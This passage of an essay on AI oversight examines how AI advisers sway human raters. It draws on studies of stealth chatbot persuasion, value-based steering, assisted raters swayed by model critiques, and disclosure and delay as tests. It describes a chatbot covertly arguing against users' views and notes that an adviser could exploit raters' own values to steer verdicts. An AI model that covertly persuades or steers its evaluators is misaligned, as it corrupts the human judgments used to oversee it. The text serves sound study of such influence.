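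People are much harder to influence when they have not set out to discuss the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. After eight weeks, this group's opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, one openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

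The main reason was lack of exposure. For forty percent of people assigned to the stealth chatbot, basic income never came up in conversation, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. Raters' situation is closer to the open conversation, because their job is to read the adviser's analysis of the exact question they are judging.

### Sharing a decision or sharing the reasons

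A person can accept an adviser's decision while rejecting the reasons for it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied which kind of agreement people want. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed each person eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. Participants chose the adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

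| Adviser | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Argued from the person's values for the opposite decision | 40% |
| Argued from the person's values for the decision those values favoured | 31% |
| Recommended that decision for reasons based on a competing value | 29% |

The most popular adviser therefore shared people's values but disagreed with the decision the researchers had inferred from them. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative grounded in what they care about. However, the researchers didn't ask participants what they would decide, so some may have agreed with the adviser all along. The preference for this adviser also faded when participants picked one for new tasks, such as drafting a message or acting on their behalf.

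The study measured which adviser people chose, so it can't show whether anyone would have changed a verdict. But it suggests that overseers should record a rater's reasons along with the verdict. A changed verdict resembles Lonnie's switch from milk to clear fluids if the rater still cares about the same things but has learned that another option serves them better. If the rater now appeals to a different value, the overseer has more reason to ask where that value came from.

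An adviser could still steer a rater by appealing to familiar values. In one dilemma, a person must choose between attending a friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. An adviser could argue that caring for the friend means going to the party, or that it means staying home because overextending oneself would harm the friendship in the long run. For all eight dilemmas, the researchers wrote arguments using each of the two competing values to support each decision. A capable adviser could do the same and use a rater's own values to lead them to either answer.

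### A question about music

An item from Shi and colleagues' study of assisted raters shows how hard it is to call a changed preference a mistake. A user asks a chatbot whether any studies have found that music has bad effects on hormones. Raters choose between two replies that make the same four numbered points. Reply A ends with a question about whether these resemble what the user saw in a movie, while Reply B instead has a generic introduction and conclusion.

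The original user preferred A, and so did all three unaided raters. Three other raters saw candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that criticised A because the question about a movie seemed out of place, and all three chose B. Another three worked through smaller questions that Gemini 3 Flash had already answered. According to those answers, the user had not mentioned a movie, A's ending was irrelevant or invented, and B was better overall. These three raters also chose B.

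By the study's answer key, the unaided raters were right and all six assisted raters were wrong. But unlike the original user, the raters never saw the earlier part of the conversation. A's question was a thoughtful follow-up if the user had already described a movie, and a strange mistake if not. The assisted raters' objection was sensible given what they could see.

The answer key also records one user's preference, while the raters' task was to choose the reply they themselves preferred. A rater who likes a formal introduction can disagree with that user without making an error. To predict the user's choice, a rater would need to know something about the user.

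The unaided raters' success is weak evidence that they understood the user better. On the test items from this dataset, unaided committees matched the original user's choice 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. But when they disagreed with Sonnet on near-identical pairs like this one, they matched the user in 42 cases and Sonnet did in 25. On the other pairs, Sonnet led 75 to 28.

The item does raise a legitimate concern about influence. Gemini's supposed breakdown of the task included the question of which reply was better overall, along with Gemini's answer. A similar item involved a user who worried that streaming had changed art. All three unaided raters chose the reply that engaged with the user's specific point, which was also the original user's choice. The raters who worked through Gemini's questions all chose the more generic reply that its answers favoured. They took 57–347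 seconds, compared with 27–80 seconds for the unaided raters, so taking longer does not prove that a rater reached the verdict independently.

An overseer could learn more about the music item by showing raters the whole conversation and asking again. If a movie had come up earlier, the main objection to A would no longer apply, and raters who had chosen B because of it should switch back to A. If they still preferred B, the overseer would have better reason to treat that as their own preference.

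### Does the verdict survive disclosure?

When there is no such fact to check, an overseer can test how stable the new verdict is. One way is to reveal how the adviser produced it and then ask the judge again. The overseer might explain that the adviser had instructions to defend one reply, or show the judge considerations the adviser left out.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a related kind of disclosure on 1,500 people in the UK, who each talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without disclosure and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as AI. The shift fell to 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its persuasive goal.

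The plain AI label probably had no effect because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. An overseer should therefore disclose something the judge doesn't know, such as the adviser's goal or how it selected its evidence.

The participants saw the disclosure before the conversation, so the experiment shows that disclosure helps people resist persuasion, but not whether it would lead them to abandon a view they had already formed. The experiments on wrong medical advice give some reason to doubt that it would, because people kept repeating an AI's errors after researchers had removed the AI.

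A verdict that fails the test may still be sound, because people told that an adviser has an agenda may reject its good arguments along with its bad ones. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that perceived political bias made people rate a chatbot as less persuasive and made them less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. An overseer could reduce this problem by letting the judge check the adviser's main claims after the disclosure and before answering again.

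### Does it survive a delay?

A second way is to wait. Most AI persuasion fades, as three follow-ups show:

| Conversation | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Praise of social media, in Velez and colleagues' study | 3 weeks | 60% |
| GPT-4o on political issues, in the 2025 UK experiments | 1 month | 36–42% |
| AI on UK policies, in the 2026 comparison with human persuaders | 5–10 months | 14% |

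In the last study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. These are group averages, so they don't show whether a few people kept their new opinion in full or many kept a little of it. To find out, an overseer would need to ask each judge again. As with factual questions, the overseer would also need a control group that answers twice without help, because some judges would change their answers anyway.

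A judge who returns to an old opinion may have forgotten good reasons for changing it, so the return doesn't prove that the adviser manipulated them. Giving the judge a short, accurate summary of the arguments on both sides before they answer a second time would help to separate forgetting from reconsideration.

Lasting change also doesn't prove that the new verdict was well informed. The AI's effect was still detectable after several months, although the accuracy of its claims had made little difference to how persuasive they were. Waiting can filter out verdicts that depended on the pressure or excitement of a conversation, but a false belief can easily last for months.

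### Does it survive an adviser of the opposite leaning?

The opposite-adviser test described earlier also works for value judgments, but the result means something different. If each adviser can persuade the person on a factual question, at least one of the resulting verdicts is wrong. On a question of value, both verdicts may be reasonable, and the person may have no settled view for a rating to measure.

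The trolley experiments come close to this test. In the first, opposite advice produced a 38-point gap in judgments, so at least 38% of the participants in that comparison would have sided with ChatGPT whichever answer it gave. But each participant saw only one piece of advice, so we can't tell which participants those were. To find out whether a particular rater would do the same, an overseer would have to give that rater both pieces of advice.

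The order in which a rater hears the advisers may matter, as in Sobel's puzzle about sampling one life after another. The overseer could randomise which adviser goes first, or show both arguments together. If a rater sides with whoever spoke last, recording that rater as undecided is more accurate than counting either answer as a preference. A rater who gives the same answer in both orders has a more stable view, but prejudice can be stable too, so the overseer would still want to know whether the view rests on a factual mistake.
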